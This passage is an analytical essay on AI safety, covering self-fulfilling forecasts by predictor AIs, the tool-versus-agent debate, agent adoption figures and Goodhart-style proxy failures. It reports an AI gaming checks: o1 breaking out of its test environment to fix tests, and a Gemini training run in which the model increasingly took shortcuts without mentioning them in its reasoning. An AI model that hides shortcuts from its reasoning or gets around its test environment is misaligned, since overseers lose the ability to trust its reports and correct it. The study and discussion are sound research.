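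In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if its answer had no influence on the world. In their 2026 safety case, they instead account for that influence by treating the announcement of an answer as an action. They train the predictor to estimate how likely failure would be after each possible announcement. Each estimate has only one correct value given the data, so the predictor has no choice between correct answers.

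Separate software, which they call the scaffold, then looks for a forecast that would still be accurate after people had read it. In symbols, it looks for a value q such that

q = probability of failure if the system announces q

Forecasts of 2% and 99.9% both meet this condition. The scaffold must choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues would allow it to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, in which case it would announce 2%. A guardrail meant to prevent bank failures should also block the 99.9% forecast if announcing no forecast would leave the bank much safer. The regulator's contest would break the rule against selecting predictors by their results in use.

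This is a good answer to the worry that the predictor will manipulate people. But whoever writes the scaffold's rules now decides which forecast comes true. Few people would object to saving the bank, but the choice would be much more contentious in an election where each of two accurate forecasts would make a different candidate win.

### Giving a range instead of choosing a number

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes a way to avoid letting an oracle choose between several accurate answers. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, doesn't mind if an oracle influences people, since they consult it in order to act on what they learn. He objects to the choice between answers because a capable system could learn to use it to get outcomes it favoured. He also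 rejects asking what would happen if the answer had no influence, because someone will read the answer and that situation won't occur.

His oracle would report a set of probabilities. It first estimates the bank's risk of failure if the oracle gave no answer, say 3%. It next estimates the risk after announcing 3%, which might be 2.5%, and adds that to the set. It then considers every selection a reader could make from these two values, adds the resulting risks to the set, and repeats the process as the set grows. Rounding the answers outward, for example to two decimal places, ensures that the process ends.

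Before any rounding, the oracle is looking for a set C that satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

where f(C′) is the probability of failure if readers adopt C′, a part of the reported set, as their own view. Every value in C could come true if people acted on some part of the answer, and no way of acting on it leads outside C. Several sets may meet this condition, but a theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that one of them is the smallest. The oracle reports that one, so it has nothing to choose.

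Heitzig shows that the answer is often simple if the oracle may report only a continuous range. The range then runs from the risk without any announcement to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasts would eventually reach. For the calm bank, the range is 2% to 3%. This result holds if announcing a higher risk never lowers the real one, small changes in the announcement never cause sudden jumps, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single values inside it.

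The result is less comforting if the depositors are already nervous. Suppose the risk without any announcement is 40%, and at that level each new forecast alarms people more. The oracle would report a range from 40% to 99.9%, which could itself start a run. If a forecast of 2% would still calm the depositors, LawZero's scaffold could announce it and save the bank. The oracle could not do the same, because Heitzig's rule stops it from favouring any outcome, even the better one.

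He also offers a version that includes every self-fulfilling value, but for this bank the range would run from 2% to 99.9%, which would give depositors almost no information. Choosing between the versions is a human judgement, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. He also doesn't know how best to estimate people's reactions to announcements that are never made, since only reactions to the actual announcement can be observed. He presents the method as a possible rule for LawZero's scaffold, though the scaffold currently releases a single answer and would have to accept a range.

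### Honest forecasts for a harmful institution

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a public summary of the safety case, concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. That may be true of the risk that the predictor develops its own goals, but it isn't true in general. The health score's cost forecasts were accurate and still put Black patients at a disadvantage. If a hospital had asked Scientist AI to predict the same costs, the forecasts might have been even more accurate, but the same patients would have missed out, because the mistake was asking for a forecast of costs.

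Institutions would also decide what counts as harm. In the safety case, people specify the harm that the guardrail should prevent, and Bengio and colleagues don't try to settle whether those people have chosen well. A government could set the guardrail to prevent unrest and then use the predictor to find out which opposition groups were most likely to grow. The predictor's answers could be honest and serve no hidden goal, and still help the government stay in power.

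Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger in their 2025 proposal. They describe users who model how people vote to suppress opposition, or who write propaganda to influence elections. Users could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it, and commercial pressure may encourage them to. Bengio and colleagues propose guardrails against such uses, but say that technical measures cannot solve these problems without laws and international treaties.

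Dependence on the predictor would also weaken the guardrail. The safety case assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. This makes sense when someone asks how to build a bomb, but withholding an answer could cause harm when a hospital relies on the predictor to allocate care. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. The risk that individually acceptable answers add up to harm is also greater in a large institution. A welfare office might ask for thousands of forecasts a day, none of which looks harmful enough to block.

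## The view that powerful tools end up working as agents

Scientist AI is a recent version of an older proposal to build powerful AI that gives advice and leaves people to act on it. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the organisation now called MIRI for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent. Holden Karnofsky wrote it to explain why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he was helping to run, did not recommend the organisation to donors. His critics doubt that a powerful tool would stay a tool for long.

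### Google Maps as a model for advanced AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He described such a program as first calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given its data, and then showing the result to a user. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can leave out the instructions for acting. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a tool to mislead anyone, because neither step involves getting its advice accepted.

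Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore MIRI's theories about making agents safe, so the right defence was security measures to stop such people. That is a fair point against MIRI, but in making it he accepts that people might build agents even if a safer tool exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He thought much of the difficulty was hidden in showing the result to a user. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommended a pawn move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might be unable to check its reasoning at all. Users would then ask for plans they could understand, and the system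 would have to choose explanations by predicting their effect on the user's beliefs, so it would be optimising something about a person.

In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer scores well because the disease is gone at no cost. As with the self-fulfilling forecast of a bank failure, the system can give this answer without ill will if its scoring rule leaves out what the patient wanted.

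Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that most software works as a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval, because getting human advice would not be worth the effort. He thought a planning tool would need much the same safety work as an agent, but he did not conclude that it was a bad idea.

Karnofsky's distinction works well for driving directions, since a driver knows the destination and will usually notice a bad turn. It gives less protection on problems where nobody can check the plan, which are the ones people would most want a superhuman planner for.

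### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools economically. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a person accounts for a share h of the time that each decision takes, then

maximum speed-up from improving everything else = 1 ÷ h

Suppose a person and a program each need one second per decision. Removing the person would double the speed. If engineers instead keep the person and make the program 100 times faster, a decision takes 1.01 seconds, so the process is only about twice as fast as before. Removing the person would then make it another 101 times faster. The speed gained by removing the person therefore grows as the program gets faster.

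The human may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, weaker players did well by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a misclick.

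This is a good argument that people will let software act without approval, but it doesn't show that the software will plan. High-frequency trading programs, one of Gwern's main examples, buy and sell in microseconds with nobody watching each order. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's essay *Tools want to become agents* thought such a program was no more an agent than a shotgun rigged to fire when someone opens a door. A system that acts without a person's approval is no longer a tool, but it can still be a non-agentic optimiser.

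Gwern also claims that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system learns more from the same effort if it can choose which examples to study, how long to work on each and when to look something up. Medical researchers get a similar benefit when they check a trial's results as they arrive, since they can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and then does whatever a tool would do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

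But Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include the way a language model's attention mechanism selects which parts of a text to focus on. This selection makes the model more capable but gives it no information about its operators or its off switch, and so none of the strategic awareness that worries Carlsmith. The proof also covers only performance, and a bank might prefer a slightly less accurate credit scorer whose scores the bank could explain to a regulator. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

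Language models also provide some evidence against his second claim, because they acquired a great deal of knowledge without acting. Developers spent nearly all the computing power behind GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on training it to predict a fixed collection of text. A little further training turned the predictor into a chatbot. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has defended the view that most of the intelligence comes from large static predictors, and that agents are a specialised product built on top of them. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and learns from the results, so training is now less dominated by prediction. Even the earlier division was not very reassuring, because if a small addition can turn a predictor into something that acts, anyone who has the predictor needs little more to build an agent.

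### When the best plan is to put the tool in charge

Armstrong argues in the essay that, for almost any goal, the best plan a sufficiently clever planning tool could find would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. An owner who asks for the best way to use the available money, energy and influence also has the tool itself, which may be the most effective resource of all. The plan might not say this openly. It might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always take its advice.

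One commenter on the essay objected that Google Maps does not send people to Timbuktu when they ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another argued that a tool that does one finite task and stops has no reason to create agents. The reply was that stopping after suggesting a plan does not limit what the plan contains.

Whether a tool ends up working as an agent depends largely on which plans it can evaluate. Google Maps can propose only routes, so it cannot propose putting itself in charge. Credit scorers and feed rankers are similarly limited. Armstrong's argument applies to a general planner that can evaluate any action, including changes to its own software. Nobody in the discussion established how far the argument would hold for systems that people build.

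Someone else asked how to keep people from making a tool more like an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This gradual change requires no cunning plan and is closer to what companies have done since. *Aren't AIs just tools*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies build agents because customers want them and investors are excited about them. It also argues that training makes models more like agents as tasks get harder. For example, OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

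### Drexler's many services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubted that anyone would need a single all-purpose agent. He expected advanced AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. One of these services would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. To search for cancer treatments, separate systems might model cells, plan experiments and compare research proposals, while doctors, patients and regulators kept their roles.

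Drexler agreed that software would take over decisions where speed is critical, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. He thought strategic decisions were different because leaders have time to think. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest several excellent options, and choosing among them can be quick. He expected senior people to keep making that choice unless someone forced them out.

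This is a sensible limit on Gwern's argument from speed. But a leader who chooses among plans that only a machine understands may have little control, which was Yudkowsky's worry in 2012. Drexler's answer was to have independent AI systems compete to find faults in one another's proposals. That would help more if the systems had different weaknesses than if they had all learned the same mistake.

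Some of Drexler's services are themselves agents. He did not object to a system that plans and carries out a bounded task and then stops. He saw little value in an agent that modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the wider world, though he expected people to build one eventually unless someone prevented it. In a later update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he still thought the services model fitted reality quite well. But a single language model could now do many different jobs, and he thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected.

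Drexler also thought that bounded services could be harmful. People were already using AI to make games more addictive and to make messages appealing whether or not they were true. He expected more advanced systems to have "enormous scope" to please the people they harm.

### People as the missing planner

The dangerous system Carlsmith describes combines advanced capability with planning and strategic awareness. An AI system and its user could have all three together, even if the AI supplied only the capability. For example, if the AI is extraordinarily good at persuasion or at breaking into computers, the user can make the plans and watch for anyone who might interfere.

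A modified version of Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment illustrates this view. In the original, an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible decides to turn all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In the modified version, the system is superb at producing paperclips but has no strategy and doesn't understand that anyone might stop it. A person who wants power writes step-by-step plans for the system, guides it whenever it needs strategic judgement, hides the operation and expands it wherever that brings more power. Everyone else could end up permanently disempowered or dead, just as in the original.

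Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a simpler case of the same arrangement. It was a sophisticated weapon with no strategy of its own, and the people behind it spent years planning the attack.

A defender of Carlsmith could object that the person and the machine together have all three properties, so the catastrophe still involves an agent. That is correct, but who does the planning matters in practice. Governments can use laws, access controls and the police against a dangerous person, but preventing an AI system from forming its own dangerous plans is an unsolved technical problem. A person directing a system also has to communicate with it and acquire resources, which investigators might notice. And autonomous agents aren't limited by how many systems one person can direct at once.

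The modified version is less frightening than the original in one respect, because human attention is limited, but it could happen sooner because it requires less of the machine. The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks that withholding agency from AI is enough to make it safe. However, the person in the example seeks power on purpose, so it does not show that a tool with a bad objective could cause a catastrophe when nobody is planning one.

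### How much people delegated by mid-2026

Companies now sell their leading models as software agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a study of Codex by OpenAI and three American universities. Among active users of OpenAI's products at other organisations, almost none used Codex in August 2025, but about 17% did by June 2026.

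The study also measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. The table gives the figures for 11 June 2026, from Vaughan's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) and Virtualization Review's *Codex Study Points to Work's Agentic AI Future with Some Surprises* (2026).

| Users | Share using Codex | Codex's share of Codex and ChatGPT output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all, each week | 99.8% |
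| Other organisations | 17.3% over 28 days | 63.3% |
| Individuals | Under 1% over 28 days | 16.5% |

At other organisations, about a sixth of users accounted for nearly two-thirds of the output. Token counts make agents look more common than they are, because an agent produces a lot of text while it works. Most users still had a chatbot. OpenAI's staff may show what happens when agents cost the user nothing and everyone knows how to use them, though they also work for the company that sells the product. Agent use there has spread beyond programmers. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the company's average lawyer or recruiter now produces more than 85% of their output with Codex.

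Anthropic's figures rise less steadily. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *Anthropic Economic Index report* that conversations in which users simply handed Claude a task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. A broader measure of automation, which includes tasks that need a little feedback, fell four percentage points to 45% in November 2025, while people worked together with Claude in 52% of conversations (Anthropic, 2026). But these figures are for the Claude.ai chat service, and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) warns that chats no longer fully show how people use its models. For a blog post or article, a typical chat took 13 rounds of discussion, while a typical Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

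Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the closest look at how users and Claude divide decisions. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session and listed the important decisions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users who knew their subject well got more than twice as many actions from each prompt as novices.

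These agents still get most of their goals from people, which is roughly the division of labour in the modified paperclip example. They also resemble Drexler's services, since most sessions have a bounded task. But the sample leaves out runs that involve no person, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use, so people probably make a smaller share of decisions overall. Gwern was right that users would want software that acts, but the figures cannot show whether that software will go on to seek power.

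### Systems that still only score, rank or forecast

Agents have not replaced every narrower system, and the June report suggests this is partly because in some tasks the request largely determines the answer. The report graded how much Claude decided for itself, and calculations, translations and answers to questions received the lowest grades. Building a website leaves far more to decide, and users delegate more of those decisions.

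Credit and health scores are like calculations in this respect. Someone has already chosen the target, and the system has to produce one number per person. An agent that spent an hour gathering different evidence about each applicant would cost more and make the scores harder to compare. Forecasts can also remain separate from action, because many people use the same forecast for different decisions. A software agent may still consult a score or forecast, but the system that produces it need not become an agent.

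Rankers have moved further from being tools. Gwern notes that YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning, so that the ranker could learn from the results of its own recommendations. The new ranker still only chooses videos, but nobody approves each choice, so it is a non-agentic optimiser and no longer a tool.

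## The view that pursuing the wrong objective well is enough

Another view of the danger is that it matters little whether a system is an agent. If its objective leaves out something people need, and it pursues that objective effectively for long enough, it could cause a catastrophe that nobody planned. A video ranker that acts without approval but makes no plans is a good test case for this view.

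### From Wiener's bottle factory to Russell's missing variables

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early statement of this view. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine must always stay under its makers' control because nothing can come out of it that they did not put in. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, draughts programs could already beat the people who wrote them.

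His main concern was speed, because people might understand what a fast machine was doing only after it had finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, a huge stock of unsaleable bottles may have bankrupted him. Nothing in the factory plans or resists while it makes bottles as the owner asked.

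Wiener also considered a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Engineers could not train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might follow a strategy that met those rules but destroyed the country.

Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". The warning applies only if people can't interfere in time, but Wiener thought they could easily fail to do so even when they had the power to stop the machine, because they might not know when to use it. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the brain receives no signals about where the limbs are.

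Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, turned the warning into a claim about optimisation. When an objective includes only some of the variables that an outcome depends on, an optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those, the result may be very bad for them. For example, a heating controller that only minimises the fuel bill would turn the heating off in midwinter, because its objective gives no weight to warmth.

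The word "often" is necessary because a neglected variable is at risk only if changing it helps achieve the objective. Changing the colour of the boiler, for example, would not help the same controller save fuel. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* also points out that Russell's claim is not obviously true in general.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out exactly when this kind of neglect becomes disastrous. In their model, utility is a number for how well off people are overall, and it rises with each of several attributes of the world. The attributes share limited resources, so beyond some point the only way to increase one is to reduce another. The optimiser gets a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can.

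In the simplest case, two goods, x and y, share a budget, so that x + y = 10, and the proxy measures only x. The table starts at x = 2 and y = 8, and compares two assumptions about what people want.

| x (the proxy) | y (neglected) | Utility if it equals ln x + ln y | Utility if it equals √x + √y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
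| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| 10 | 0 | no lower limit | 3.16 |

As x rises from 2 to 5, the proxy increases and people become better off, so anyone who checked at that point would conclude that the proxy worked. When x reaches 8, the proxy has quadrupled, but people are only as well off as they were at the start.

After that, the two columns diverge. In the logarithmic column, every halving of y lowers utility by the same 0.69, so utility falls without limit as y approaches zero. This reasonably describes an essential good such as food or breathable air, since no amount of x can make up for having none. In the square-root column, people who lose all of y end up about a quarter worse off than when they started, a loss they could survive. Whether pursuing the wrong objective ends in catastrophe therefore depends on whether the neglected good is essential.

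Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The simpler one is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every neglected attribute will be at its minimum. If y were above its minimum, the optimiser could raise the proxy by converting some of y into x, so it would not have settled. They point out that this outcome may not be bad, because the minimum might be tolerable.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. Choose any level of utility, however low. The optimiser is certain to end up below it if two conditions hold:

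- Going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the chosen level. (Mathematically, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set.)
- At least one neglected attribute can fall low enough.

The proof considers all possible states whose utility is at or above the chosen level. Under the compactness condition, one of these acceptable states has the highest proxy score. From there, the optimiser could still raise the proxy by slightly reducing a neglected attribute to increase one that the proxy measures. An optimiser that keeps raising the proxy must therefore leave the acceptable states altogether. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the compactness condition fails, the optimiser can push some incomplete proxy as high as possible while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

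In the table, ln y has no minimum, while √y cannot go below zero, so only the logarithmic version allows an unlimited loss.

The theorem doesn't depend on how the optimiser works or on which attribute the proxy leaves out. A proxy that counted 99 of 100 valued attributes could still lead to disaster if the omitted one could fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider it impractical, if not impossible, for designers to avoid this by listing every valued attribute.

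*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which Hadfield-Menell wrote with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares the problem to drafting a contract, where people also have to turn their intentions into fixed terms and never manage to cover every situation. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that a human employee may have interests that conflict with the employer's, whereas an AI system has only the objective that people programmed. That objective can still conflict with people's interests just because they left something out of it.

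### A feed ranker in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a feed ranker. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build the proxy from revenue and engagement quality. Utility is the sum of all four attributes. The squares of the four values can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention.

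Suppose the two counted attributes start at 1 and the two neglected ones at 7, which gives a utility of 16. As the ranker shifts attention toward the counted attributes, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It falls back to 16 when the counted attributes reach 7 and the neglected ones fall to 1. If the ranker then reduces both neglected attributes to zero, the proxy rises by only about 1%, from 14 to 14.1, but utility drops by 12%, from 16 to 14.1.

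That loss is limited, and with these formulas it could never become a catastrophe. The example still shows that a system could do this damage just by scoring and sorting posts. Unlike the planners Carlsmith worries about, the ranker makes no calculations about power, and it reduces diversity only because diversity takes up space in the feed.

But a real ranker can usually reduce only what its outputs affect. A credit scorer with a terrible objective, for example, cannot use up the world's food. The theorem assumes that the optimiser can reduce a neglected attribute far enough, which is a large assumption for a system that chooses among a few thousand posts.

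Someone who holds this view could reply that the optimiser doesn't have to be a single piece of software. A company might change its ranker every week, keep whichever version earns the most and invest the profits in reaching more people. Each version would be narrow, but the company and its ranker together could affect far more than any version alone. Since the theorem doesn't depend on how the optimiser works, it would apply to the combination too. That makes the argument more plausible, though the system would then include people again, who can change their minds.

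The model also leaves out permanent damage. Someone who took control when x was 9.99 and y was 0.01 could immediately return to 5 and 5 and recover everything. In reality, a society that had nearly run out of an essential good might not survive long enough to do so. The theorem explains how severe a loss can become, but not whether the loss would be permanent, as an existential catastrophe must be.

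### Four ways a measure can fail

The theorem is closely related to Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. The more familiar wording is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant later divided the law into four forms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise.

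The regressional form occurs whenever a proxy is an imperfect guide to the goal. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a basketball team chooses players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. This is the easiest form to deal with, since a coach who knows how weakly height predicts skill can expect less from the tallest candidate.

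In the extremal form, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy was a good guide. Height may help a player up to a point, but some of the tallest people in history had illnesses that made walking hard. A coach could not have learned this by studying ordinary players. The feed ranker has a similar problem, because early tests cover only the period when the proxy and utility rise together.

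The causal form occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a program that grades a chatbot's answers. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so the program may learn to reward length. Training the chatbot to score well then produces longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial form, someone deliberately games the measure, like a basketball candidate who wears thick soles to seem taller. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged its models too weak to do this. It expected that later models might be able to, and warned that the patterns it had found could then break down.

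Only the adversarial form requires someone with a strategy, and that may be a person rather than the AI system. A spammer who learns what a feed ranker ranks highly can exploit it even if the ranker has no strategy.

### When harder optimisation stops helping

Goodhart's law is often harmless. Schools, hospitals and companies use imperfect measures, and many do better with them than they would with none. Theorists have recently tried to explain when optimising a measure harder will make things worse.

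El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use a very simple model:

M = G + ξ

M is the measured score, G is what people want and ξ is the error. What happens at high scores depends on how often very large errors occur.

If both G and the error follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose the two are also independent and have the same spread. A candidate who scores 4 points above average is then really about 2 points above average, and one who scores 6 points above is really about 3 above. Choosing the highest score gives only half the measured improvement, but a higher score is still better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law.

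The result changes if the error has a thicker tail than true quality, so that huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the test that adds up to 1,000 points to their score. In a group of ten, probably nobody exploits the flaw, and the winner is about 1.5 points better than average. In a group of 100,000, about 100 candidates exploit it, and the winner is almost certainly whoever gained the most from it. That person's true quality is likely to be about average, so searching the larger group produces a worse choice.

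In the most severe case El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, the true values of the top candidates fall as their scores rise. They suggest that this could happen with almost any algorithm that changes a complex environment, even one without machine learning. They also think ordinary tests would miss it, because a test before release doesn't include the changes the algorithm later causes. But they infer this from a simple model, and someone would have to measure a particular system's errors to know whether those errors have thick tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to cases where the error and the goal are not independent.

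Thick-tailed errors alone need not cause a catastrophe. In the example, the winner is only ordinary, so the search was wasted effort. The damage is much greater if the search also uses up something essential, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. A ranker could find posts with extremely high scores that nobody values and produce a useless feed, but people could die if a country's food or medicine depended on choices made the same way.

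### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A mistake at Google shows how a proxy can appear to improve while the underlying problem gets worse. Google's models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice when a model takes a shortcut, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning.

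Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

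In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent. This suggests that the penalty caused them to disappear in the penalized run.

The penalty used mentions of shortcuts as a proxy for taking them. This is mostly the causal form of Goodhart's law, since a model that stops mentioning a shortcut hasn't necessarily stopped taking it. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have reported a great improvement. The model didn't need a plan to deceive anyone, because training reinforced whatever avoided the penalty, including leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning.

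The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Even at the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Google found and published the mistake, and now cites it as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. But the example is worrying in one respect, because the mistake damaged the evidence people would need to correct it. Wiener feared that operators would lack the information to intervene, and here the optimisation itself removed some of it.

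### Stopping early

The theorem assumes that the optimiser never stops. Stopping it early could help, but designers can't tell from the proxy alone when to do so. In the table, the best time is when x reaches 5, yet x rises from 5 to 6 just as it rose from 4 to 5. Finding that point requires measuring y as well, and designers often leave a good out of the objective because they can't measure it. If they had a reliable measure of community well-being, they could have included it in the feed ranker's proxy.

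Stopping early helps little in the worst case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimiser that destroys an enormous amount of a neglected attribute to gain a tiny amount of one that it counts. Only switching it off immediately guarantees that it does no harm, and then it does no good either. They call this result "unsatisfying" and go on to assume that the optimiser doesn't waste resources, meaning that it may take from a neglected attribute only to increase one that it counts.

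That assumption is reasonable for a feed, where removing one kind of post makes room for another, but less so for a factory that poisons a river to save a little on waste disposal.

### Limiting the system's impact

People could also forbid the optimiser to change anything its proxy objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the omitted attributes stay fixed and the proxy values the others as people do, any gain in the proxy is also a gain for people.

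This works only if some resources are unused. Starting from x = 2 and y = 5, a system that holds y fixed can use the spare budget to raise x to 5, which increases the logarithmic utility from 2.30 to 3.22. But at x = 2 and y = 8 the budget is fully used, so the system cannot raise x, even though people would be better off with more x and less y.

A larger difficulty is that designers would have to protect attributes they haven't listed. Some researchers have therefore proposed penalizing an AI system for its overall effect on the world. One version compares what happens with what would have happened if the system had never existed. This could be a sensible precaution for a new system, but it would be harder to apply to one that institutions already depend on, because removing that system would also have a large impact.

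Even an instruction to keep something normal can cause trouble. Suppose a system gets a score of −(v − 15)², which is highest when some variable v equals 15. Its average score is then

−(average of v − 15)² − variance of v

where the variance measures how much v fluctuates. If v already averages 15, the system can still improve its score by removing the fluctuations. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that this could give an AI system a reason to take control of the world to keep v steady. This objection depends much more on agency than the theorem does. A thermostat with the same objective would only switch the heating on and off more often.

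Developers of language models use a milder limit, a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* cites *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which concludes that such a penalty doesn't solve the problem when the errors have thick tails. An example suggests why. If one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw worth a million points, the average score rises by 1,000, but 99.9% of the answers are the same as before, so the penalty is small.

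### Updating the objective

The most promising reply is to keep changing the objective. Companies do this all the time, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think designers should revise objectives as conditions change.

One proposal is for the proxy to count the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, meaning the utility people gain for each unit of shared resources spent on them. With logarithmic utility, the sensitivity of x is 1/x. At x = 2 and y = 8, the sensitivity is 0.5 for x and 0.125 for y, so the proxy should count x. When both reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and optimization should stop. If the starting values were reversed, the proxy should count y.

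Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small improvements in a proxy chosen this way are real improvements, as long as the optimiser doesn't waste resources. People can then take many small steps, checking the sensitivities after each one.

The system must move only a short distance in the time people take to react. One that moved 5 units between reviews would have the same problem as Wiener's bottle factory. It could go from x = 4 and y = 6 to x = 9 and y = 1, and utility would fall from 3.18 to 2.20 before anyone looked, even though the objective was right when the step began.

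Combining updates with limits on impact gives the best result in the model. Suppose three goods share a budget of 12 and start at 2, 4 and 6. The designer tells the system to balance the goods to which utility is most and least sensitive, those at 2 and 6, and to leave the other alone. Both move to 4, and the logarithmic utility rises from 3.87 to 4.16, the highest possible. With more goods, repeating the process still leads to the best outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that each method is hard to put into practice, and the combination requires both.

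### Who would make the correction

The theorem applies to an optimiser that people leave alone with a fixed objective. In the same model, a well-informed person who keeps intervening can do very well, so the theorem gives less reason for pessimism than it first appears to. But the person must be able to see the neglected goods and change the system before the damage becomes serious, and must also want to change it.

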